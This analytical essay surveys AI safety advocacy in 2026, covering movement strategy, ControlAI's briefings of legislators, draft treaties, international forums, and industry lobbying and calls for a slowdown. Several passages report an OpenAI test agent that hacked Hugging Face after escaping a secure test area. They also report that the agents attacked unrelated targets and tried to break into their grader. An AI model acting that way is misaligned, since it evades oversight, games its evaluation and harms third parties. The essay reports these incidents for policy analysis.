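One of his objections is that AI policy changes too quickly for a mass movement. People join to win a particular demand, and often see a change of demand as betrayal. But the best policy depends on how good Chinese models are, and on how much of a system's ability comes from its initial training, later training or the computing power it uses while answering, all of which keep changing. A movement formed around pausing at GPT-4's level, or around regulating models by the amount of computation used to train them, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025.

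Leicht compared this with the Brexit campaign, which united people with very different motives behind a single goal. Afterwards, nobody could transfer that support to another cause. He thought the safety movement had no goal that big, because transparency rules and whistleblower protections are too modest to inspire a march.

An international ban or slowdown is a goal of that size, and it does not depend on a particular technical threshold. Campaigners could demand a treaty and let a technical body set the thresholds, as Segerie suggested for red lines. But Leicht's problem would return during negotiations, when governments could offer a weak threshold and most supporters would not be able to tell that it was weak.

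He also argues that a safety movement could not tell whether it was succeeding. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing sight of their purpose. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent successes might even do harm. For example, if public pressure led companies to stop releasing their most advanced models, they could keep using them internally. A treaty campaign could at least count ratifications, but a weak treaty might attract the most.

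Leicht also worries that other causes would take over. Arguments about loss of control have not produced a mass following, so organisers would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, inequality or the environment. Those concerns are easier to explain and easier for politicians to satisfy. The leaders might then end up running a general campaign against technology companies. Politicians could respond with popular laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk, and truthfully say that they had regulated AI.

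The October walkout partly fits this prediction, because protesters outside OpenAI held signs about water and data centres. But climate and labour activists founded that campaign and safety groups joined it, so the safety groups had no movement of their own for others to capture.

Organisers could also make real public concern look fake. Leicht says that politicians care little about 5,000 activists as voters, but treat them as a sign of what many more people think. Activists whom donors recruited and trained are a poor guide to public opinion, and politicians who learned of the donors' role might dismiss spontaneous complaints as well.

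Opponents already call AI protests manufactured. On the conservative site Hot Air, Welborn (2026) mocked a small protest in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. A partisan blog would probably have attacked the protesters anyway, so the article does not show that senators believe the accusation.

The last objection is that protesters could damage the reputation of research institutes by association. Leicht notes that the field had already suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor convicted of fraud. Protests usually attract more coverage than policy work, and opponents can use every mistake. The radical flank experiments give the objection some support, since moderates benefited when people could tell them apart from radicals.

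Leicht would prefer many narrow groups that speak for particular constituencies. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Unions could campaign on work and artists on copyright. Each group would have clear aims and be harder for another cause to capture. If one caused a scandal, the public would be less likely to blame AI safety organisations. He wants funders and established policy groups to stay out of movement-building.

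This plan suits domestic legislation better than a treaty. Artists have a direct interest in copyright law, but no profession or age group has an equally direct interest in international inspections of data centres. The landmine campaign solved a similar problem by getting specialised groups to make one shared demand. If Leicht's groups made a shared demand about superintelligence, people would start to identify them with AI safety, and they would lose the protection of being separate.

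### The replies to Leicht

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* replies that the safety community cannot keep AI out of popular politics. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, argues that Congress will deal with AI whatever safety experts do, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. If safety advocates don't take part, other people will decide what the public's anger means. The article also cites a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, so existential risk might never reach a legislature's agenda on its own.

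McCoy and Leicht disagree partly because they compare a movement with different alternatives. Leicht's alternative is quiet expert advice backed by unorganised public support, while McCoy's is a populist campaign that safety advocates have not joined. Leicht's comparison was reasonable when he wrote in 2025, but McCoy's has been more realistic, at least in the United States, since Irreplaceable and its partners organised walkouts across the country.

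The article argues that the public's worries lead towards those of the safety movement. Someone who resents a billionaire's power over their job may come to see losing control to AI as a more extreme version of the same problem. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, wants campaigners to approach parents and opponents of data centres through "side roads" that eventually lead to extinction risk. He also wants local people, rather than experts from California, to make the case. Leicht accepts that a huge gap in understanding separates insiders from everyone else, and told Transformer he had no solution.

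Some activists reject the advice to stay moderate. They doubt that modest requests win goodwill, because California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a fairly mild bill, after companies objected. They would rather make a pause politically respectable, even if governments eventually choose something less. They also think the fear of backlash is overrated, because a peaceful but poorly organised protest usually has no effect. Safety advocates who lack experience could learn from organisers in other movements, such as animal advocacy.

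Sceptics within AI safety have a better reply when it comes to treaties. They consider only drastic measures adequate, such as strict limits on how many advanced chips a private individual may own or a pause negotiated with China. They doubt that politicians will adopt such measures unless those politicians understand that companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human and have no reliable way to control them. A campaign about water use would not teach anyone that. But not every supporter needs to understand the issue as well as the officials who draft a treaty. Voters could put pressure on governments while specialists explain the danger, provided the specialists are still consulted when governments decide what to offer.

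*The AI safety movement needs normies* calls a treaty to pause the race "relatively unattainable", because of America's reduced influence abroad and the AI companies' money. It puts more hope in customers, workers, investors and voters, who can pressure companies directly. Its case for a mass movement is therefore mainly a case for changing corporate behaviour and national politics, and a reader could accept all of it and still doubt that marches will produce binding international rules.

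### How groups responded to violence

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he was allegedly trying to break into. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his bag with the names and home addresses of AI executives. He had written online about extinction from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over a couple of years. Within two days, police arrested two other people over a shooting at the same house, but no connection to the first suspect was reported.

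PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Other people familiar with the AI debate also quickly condemned the attack, but many social media users outside the debate celebrated it.

The Center for AI Safety had earlier hired Sherman to lead its public engagement, but parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. The Center said such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down once it understood the risk.

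Transformer argues that a broad movement could reduce violence by giving frightened people something useful to do. It notes that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people. The April suspect's messages complicate this argument, since he had already found an organised, non-violent group, though one case cannot show whether such groups usually calm people down.

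The celebrations show a risk that any larger alliance would face. PauseAI can forbid its members to break the law, but a coalition of dozens of organisations has no single membership to discipline, and anyone can join a public march. Partners would need to agree in advance who will act as stewards, who will speak after an attack and what conduct would lead them to expel a group.

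## Work with lawmakers, diplomats and smaller states

Some campaigners go directly to the people who would negotiate a treaty or vote on it, rather than trying to reach governments through voters with marches and pledges. They brief members of parliament, draft treaty texts, seek support from the governments of smaller states and take part in UN meetings.

### Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI, which commissioned the 2025 YouGov poll on AI "smarter than humans", campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. Its staff write to legislators they have never met, ask for a meeting and explain why experts fear human extinction. They then ask each legislator to sign a short public statement, and later to speak out or use a parliamentary procedure. *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, an account by one of the staff, describes the approach as a bet on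 "common knowledge": once enough legislators know about the problem, support should spread through their networks without ControlAI having to meet each new supporter.

According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, 125 British legislators had signed on to the group's campaign by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, about 6 per cent of the members of its two houses, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures. About three staff worked on Parliament, and they held more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign then signed. Emails were much less productive. British subscribers to the group's mailing list sent over 10,000, which won perhaps five to ten signatures.

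lgonza's comparison of ControlAI with eight other British campaigns ranks it near the top, at about 94 legislators a year. lgonza belongs to a volunteer community that works with ControlAI, and declares the conflict of interest. The comparison counts from December 2024, but the staff member's account dates the first briefings to September. Counting from September would lower ControlAI's rate to about 75 a year, behind the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on leaving the EU, at 87. Even the lower rate is high for three people working on a subject few politicians had heard of.

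Signatures do not reliably lead to laws. Zero Hour, a small climate group, has recruited 246 parliamentarians since 2020 to support a bill that Parliament has not passed. Friends of the Earth won the Climate Change Act of 2008 with a coalition of more than 100 organisations, letters from some 200,000 people and the signatures of 412 MPs. The broad alliance did better than the small, efficient team in these examples, but Friends of the Earth also had far more staff.

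More than 100 British politicians accepted the word "extinction" in ControlAI's statement, although parliamentary staff had warned the group that nobody would sign a statement containing it. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines shared this common concern and dropped the word. The wording of ControlAI's statement probably helped, because it attributes the warning to Nobel laureates, scientists and company chiefs, so a politician can sign without personally predicting anything. A half-hour conversation also allows more explanation than an email from the organisers of an open letter.

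The British statement is less demanding than ControlAI's own goal. It describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for Britain to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but it does not mention a ban or a treaty.

### What followed in Westminster

The House of Lords then held two debates in January 2026. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

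Sobel went further on 8 September with a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that the bill would create criminal offences and require the government to seek a global ban. That requirement would make the national law a step towards a treaty, but backbench bills rarely pass without government support. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back the bill and pursue an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group included 15 former ministers and that the government considered the bill the wrong approach.

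Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, secured a debate on regulating advanced AI for 19 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Eleven days later Burnham announced the Manchester Compact. He had adopted the 70 legislators' proposal to use the G20, but not the ban.

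It is hard to say how much ControlAI contributed to that. According to Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, AI was not a priority for Burnham shortly before he took office, so something changed his mind within a few months. The Prime Minister's Office credits his conversations with the AI Security Institute and with company leaders. He had telephoned Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis that weekend. The government also promised to pass the cyber security bill that Sobel had tried to amend, and to add its own amendment on a different subject, a review of whether the bill's rules should cover government services. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was still struggling to agree how far any rules should go. Campaigners may have made it easier for Burnham to talk about losing control of AI, but the institute's warning and the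 summer's hacking incidents are better documented influences.

ControlAI also has much better access to backbenchers than to ministers. lgonza reports that ministers met the AI industry about AI at least 530 times between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and met ControlAI roughly once. The comparison is a little unfair, since ControlAI chose to concentrate on Parliament and has also briefed the prime minister's office. But ministers and their officials negotiate treaties, and backbenchers can usually only press them.

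Supporters may not all want the same thing from the campaign either. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, said success would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails". She also called global regulation an urgent goal. A government could fund British AI and declare superintelligence a threat without opening international negotiations.

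### A stronger request in Canada

In Canada, ControlAI asked for a treaty from the start. Its *Campaign Statement* urges Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. Samuel Buteau, a researcher who had worked at Yoshua Bengio's institute Mila, led the briefings. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, and its staff have given evidence to four parliamentary committees.

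More than 30 Canadian legislators backed the statement at its launch in June 2026, days before the government published its national AI strategy, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. The tracker's page on the *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists Conservatives, senators and an independent among them. One MP signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois's MPs, so the number who individually chose to sign may be smaller than the total. The number of signatories is about a quarter of the number of legislators ControlAI has briefed, compared with nearly half in Britain. The more specific request may have put some legislators off, though the Canadian campaign is also newer.

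The Canadian work also brought safety groups together. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) lists witnesses at the parliamentary hearings from ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian institute where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work. Canadian House of Commons records show that one witness, Connor Leahy, urged the country to prevent superintelligence within its borders.

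No Canadian law has followed, but the government wants an international AI safety organisation. On 22 September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked with his G7 counterparts about setting one up (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). Canada later signed the Paris Call. These steps fit ControlAI's request for an international coalition, but neither would prohibit anything.

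The group has used the same method in Germany and the United States, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that more than 400 lawmakers have been briefed across four countries. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that Bernie Sanders and progressive Democrats took up a superintelligence ban in September. Pinsent Masons thought Sanders's planned bill had little chance because it ran against the Trump administration's support for AI development. Even if the bill passed, it would be a domestic law, not a treaty.

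### Two drafts of a treaty

Once legislators agree to support a treaty, they soon need to know what would be in it. Researchers have written several drafts, partly so that campaigners and friendly governments have a text to discuss.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed existing proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and offered their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Two of them work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to inform the public about existential risks. Their treaty would set a threshold for the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. Developers could train models above the threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and how the company guards against theft and leaks and manages risk. An international network of AI safety institutes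 would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

MIRI published a stricter draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to declare runs above 10²² FLOP and accept monitoring of them. It would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Governments would track advanced chips and move all but the smallest clusters into facilities that inspectors could monitor. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and its members could act against a country that tried to build superintelligence outside it. The ban would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk.

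Both drafts use the amount of computation to determine when their rules apply, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain and governments can count them. Both are written on the assumption that the limits will need revision, and both require international oversight. The conditional treaty lets a company continue unless the auditors find an unacceptable risk, whereas MIRI's draft makes a large training run illegal even if nobody has found anything wrong with the model. A campaigner's choice between them therefore depends largely on whether they trust the auditors to notice danger in time.

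That trust is hard to justify at present. Scholefield and colleagues themselves quote the British AI Security Institute's view that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Rewording a test question can change the result considerably, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. They also discuss the researcher Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help anyone do harm. Righetti wants tests that would convince a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and the policy researcher Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove that a system is safe.

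Advocates disagree even more visibly over where to set the threshold. The table shows MIRI's threshold alongside those that Scholefield and colleagues collected, including those of Miotti and Wasil, the campaigner Tolga Bilge, Oxford's Robert Trager and colleagues, and PauseAI.

| Proposal or law | Training threshold (FLOP) | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Ban |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may train; nobody may above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
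| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | International regulation applies |
| MIRI | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Permission depends on safety evaluations |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for developers |
| Biden's 2023 order | 10²⁶ | Developers report to the government |

The campaigners' highest threshold is 10,000 times their lowest. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly 300 times Miotti and Wasil's limit. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵, above every campaigner's threshold in the table. The initial figures matter less than they seem to, because better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for a given ability and any treaty would have to keep lowering its threshold. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to lower it, while other researchers think revisions might be needed every couple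 of months. The Montreal Protocol offers a precedent, because its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already controls, without ratifying a new treaty each time. A harder problem is that developers now get much of a model's ability from computation after the initial training, and experts disagree about whether to count it.

Each draft also has opponents within the movement. People who want AI development to stop now will object that the conditional treaty lets companies continue until an auditor intervenes, which may be too late. MIRI's draft, which would freeze training at a level that developers passed years ago, is unacceptable to safety researchers who want a careful company to reach superintelligence first and to those who favour a pause only later. MIRI concedes that the political will for its draft does not exist.

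Neither text offers much to the newer members of the broad alliances. Scholefield and colleagues deliberately exclude risks to jobs, the environment and global equality, because the proposals they reviewed do not address them. A union or a group fighting a data centre would have to campaign for a treaty that leaves out its main complaint. Such trade-offs are normal, and the ControlAI staff member advises advocates to decide early which parts of a policy are essential and which they can concede. But the movement has not agreed on this. MIRI considers the ban essential, while the conditional treaty treats it as a last resort.

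### A bloc of middle powers

If the United States will not negotiate, other countries could begin without it. The 70 British legislators asked Burnham for a "coalition of the willing", and ControlAI's Canadian statement reflects the same hope. Advocates of this route usually imagine three steps. First, a group of middle powers agrees on limits for itself and builds the institutions to check them. It then gives members advantages that outsiders lack, such as market access or shared technology. Finally, the United States and China decide they are better off joining than staying out.

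Guerreschi proposed an early version in 2024 in *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI*. An open coalition of states and non-governmental organisations would call an assembly to write a treaty, with votes initially weighted by population and economic output so that no single country had a veto. The first seven states and AI companies to join would receive temporary economic and political privileges, and members would share a public–private AI laboratory worth at least $15 billion. Guerreschi accepts that the assembly could not achieve its safety goals without the United States and China, but expects these benefits to attract other states first. Offering the laboratory is in tension with the treaty's purpose, because the coalition would recruit members for an agreement on dangerous AI by helping them build advanced AI.

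Middle powers control some things that American and Chinese developers need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean firms produce most of the fast memory that AI chips use, and Japanese firms supply specialised chemicals. The European market is valuable to every large AI company, and a bloc could shut out developers who refused inspection, much as Schwab suggests, drawing on the ozone treaty. The Netherlands and Japan have both supported the Paris Call, so such a bloc is conceivable.

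Using that leverage would be difficult. The Dutch government already blocks sales of ASML's best machines to China, at American urging, so it has little left to withhold. An embargo against the United States would work slowly, because data centres would keep running on the chips they already have. ASML also depends on American components, which Washington could cut off in return. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but relies on American military support. The members of any bloc that tried this would have to stay united while each faced separate threats over trade and defence.

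In 2026 the Trump administration cut off foreign access to Fable, an Anthropic model, and Manthorpe describes a panic among AI thinkers outside America. In July, the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reported the warning, and a parliamentary committee came to a similar conclusion the next day. Such a cutoff could persuade middle powers to unite, or just as easily persuade each to build its own advanced models. Berger's wish for investment in British AI shows how easily the two responses combine.

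Other advocates doubt that a coalition should start without the great powers. MIRI put the United States and China at the head of its coalition, and the experts at The Future Society's London workshop also thought those two countries had to cooperate first. Canada and Norway have led breakaway treaties before, but few middle powers could build superintelligence soon, so they would give up little by promising not to, and the promise would have little effect.

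A bloc might still do useful preparation. Members could agree on tests, train inspectors and settle how to monitor a data centre, which would leave less to negotiate if Washington or Beijing changed its mind. The body that Solomon discussed with the G7 could do some of this work. The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney had also raised it with other leaders. The United States belongs to the G7, however, so Canada would have to win its consent or build the body outside the group.

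### The Council of Europe's AI convention

States have negotiated one binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, drew it up with the EU and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. They adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

Dozens of human rights and digital rights groups signed joint appeals asking for the convention to cover companies as fully as governments and opposing a blanket exemption for national security. They had already lost some influence in early 2023, when governments moved the drafting into closed sessions, reportedly at the request of the United States.

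The groups got neither demand in full. Each country must apply the convention's duties to its public authorities, but for private companies it can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". Countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, although they must still respect international law, and the convention does not cover national defence at all. These groups had a common position, so division among them does not explain the result well. The United States and several other governments wanted the flexibility and could offer their signatures in exchange.

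The convention requires countries to assess risks, keep records, give people a way to complain and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban. It sets no limit on a system's abilities, and it does not cover research and development before a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a system far more capable than any today without coming under the convention's main duties. The OpenAI test in which an agent hacked Hugging Face might be covered as testing of this kind, but the convention would leave the American government to decide what to do about it.

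The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. This is far fewer than the nuclear test ban treaty, which requires ratification by 44 named states, because the negotiators wanted the convention to take effect without waiting for everyone. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified, so the convention does not bind the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

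Guerreschi praised the convention but judged that it fell "massively short" on the main risks to safety, and complained that it had no mechanism for improvement. The second criticism is too harsh, since the parties will hold regular conferences and can adopt amendments, though it is unclear whether they would use these to restrict frontier models.

### Civil society at the UN Global Dialogue

Rights groups still value the convention. After the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, five civil society coalitions named it as one of the frameworks that global rules should converge on. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) sets out their joint position on digital rights, gender equality and the interests of poorer countries. The coalitions asked for binding standards of public accountability throughout the production and use of AI, and for governments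 to take a precautionary approach.

They also want prohibitions or moratoria on, for example, biometric mass surveillance, harmful social scoring, manipulative design, AI that enables lethal force or chooses targets without meaningful human control, and systems that make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons significantly easier to obtain. Several of these are also among the Global Call's examples, so rights groups and safety groups could probably campaign together on weapons and manipulation. The list does not include superintelligence or self-improving systems.

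The coalitions want international human rights law to determine which uses are unacceptable. That approach gives diplomats settled legal language and existing courts and committees to work with, which capability thresholds do not. But human rights law is hard to apply to a danger that arises inside a laboratory before anyone has used the system, when there may be no identifiable person whose rights have been violated. Lawyers could argue that a state's duty to protect life covers such risks, and that argument might do more to bring the communities together than another shared slogan.

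The groups had limited chances to put any of this to governments directly. They complain that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that discussion of human rights was uneven. Their requests for the next Dialogue include help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. Who can attend depends on such practical matters, and a small organisation from a poor country may spend most of its effort arranging to attend.

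### Chinese and Western scientists

The most specific agreement on the risks that worry the safety movement came from scientists. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. Nor should any system help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or persistently mislead its designers about its ability to do any of these things.

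Later meetings dealt with enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists asked governments to prepare jointly for emergencies and to fund independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they again called for international red lines that outsiders could verify. Several of the Chinese participants advise their government or lead major institutions, so the meetings somewhat resemble the contacts between American and Soviet scientists over missile defence. However, the AI scientists have no authority to make commitments on anyone else's behalf.

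The scientists' red line covers autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. It may already apply to a real case, the agent that hacked Hugging Face. That agent had escaped a secure test area, and Ahmed cites reports that OpenAI took a week to notice. A government that wanted to act could argue that an agent capable of breaking into another company had crossed the line, while OpenAI could reply that the damage was not serious enough. An inspector would need an agreed measure of harm to settle the dispute.

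## Obstacles that a united movement would still face

Even with an agreed measure of harm, inspectors could not enter OpenAI's offices if the American government refused to let them in. The rival explanation for the lack of a treaty is that such refusals matter far more than anything campaigners do. If so, a united movement would have held larger marches and written a better draft treaty, but governments would still not have adopted it.

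### What Washington and Beijing want

The Trump administration has consistently preferred promoting AI to restricting it. Kratsios recalled that Vice President Vance had tried in Paris a year earlier to move the summits' attention "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The main reason is competition with China. On 13 September 2026 Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). A day later he called the risks a "hoax" and described himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

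Over the autumn, Trump went from denying the danger to accepting that someone should manage it, but he did not accept that this should be done by law. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

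One of his orders could also cause campaigners a practical problem. On 29 September he told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, so in the government's terms a bill to ban superintelligence would now look like a bill to ban AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that he also wanted Congress to write the term into law.

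China's government says it wants international rules hosted by the UN. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported a UN institution for AI and opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. Many developing countries that want access to AI are friendly to China at the UN, and the UN's habit of seeking consensus helps China avoid texts it dislikes. Supporting UN talks also commits China to very little, since it doesn't have to open any data centres to foreigners. Its support for UN rules is therefore weak evidence that it would accept strict ones.

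The US and Chinese governments disagree about which forum should set AI rules, as well as what the rules should say. Trump rejects global governance of AI, while China distrusts any plan that starts with America's allies. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China was describing the American companies' proposals for a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic".

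The United States and China have still managed a small agreement. In May Trump said that he and President Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", a remark that Salvador (2026) celebrated in *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support*, published by a think tank that supports Trump. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. Xi also said that the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the meeting launched a regular dialogue on AI but left competition over technology unresolved. The channel helps each government warn the other when something has gone wrong, but it does not restrict what either of them builds.

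### Industry lobbying and a vetoed law

In California, companies have already helped to defeat a bill with broad support. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required anyone developing a model that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

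Both houses of the legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people used them in risky settings. Some academics and Democratic members of Congress had also urged a veto, so the companies were not the only influence on him. The bill's supporters were already unusually united, and it is hard to see how more unity would have changed the result.

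A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Industry opposition delayed and weakened California's rules but did not stop them. A treaty would be easier to stop, since 34 of the 100 senators could block it.

The industry also has the money to try. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on American elections. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The fund wants a single national framework instead of different rules in each state. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety bill. The fund's initial budget was more than twelve times the $8 million that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on advertisements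 in five states. The fund could affect a treaty without mentioning one, by leading candidates to expect well-funded opposition if they support AI rules.

Some of the industry's money, however, supports regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei has also promised "substantial financial backing" for policies that include a law on testing frontier models. Campaigners who treat the industry as a single opponent may miss the chance to use this split, but accepting Anthropic's help would lose them the allies who regard the company as part of the problem.

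### The company heads who asked for a slower pace

The split widened in 2026. In the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to slow development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said AI development should slow down.

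The most detailed plan, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives two reasons for changing course. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to break into the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones.

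His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check training as well as finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, the United States and its allies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

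*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes how Amodei ranked four possible international agreements by difficulty. The table adds what inspectors would probably have to examine to enforce each one.

| Agreement, from easiest to hardest | What inspectors would have to examine |
|---|---|
| Ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Each model's safeguards, and evidence of misuse |
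| Test models before release | Unreleased models |
| Set a speed limit on AI that improves itself | A company's internal research and use of computing power |
| Substantially limit the overall rate of development, or pause it | Every large data centre, including any secret ones |

Other company heads broadly agreed but wanted different arrangements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right and had already proposed an industry-funded standards body. Musk wanted competitors to spend a week or two testing one another's models. Satya Nadella of Microsoft liked the idea of embedded evaluators but said that a handful of companies must not control the process. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere objected more sharply to rules written by "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

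Two of the most powerful executives rejected a coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that developers use, said "we don't need any new laws" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

The White House responded on 29 September with its voluntary accord, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". Basu reports that it provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and vaguely mentions future laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Meta and Nvidia signed two weeks after their chief executives had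 dismissed the calls for a slowdown, which suggests that the accord will not slow the two companies much.

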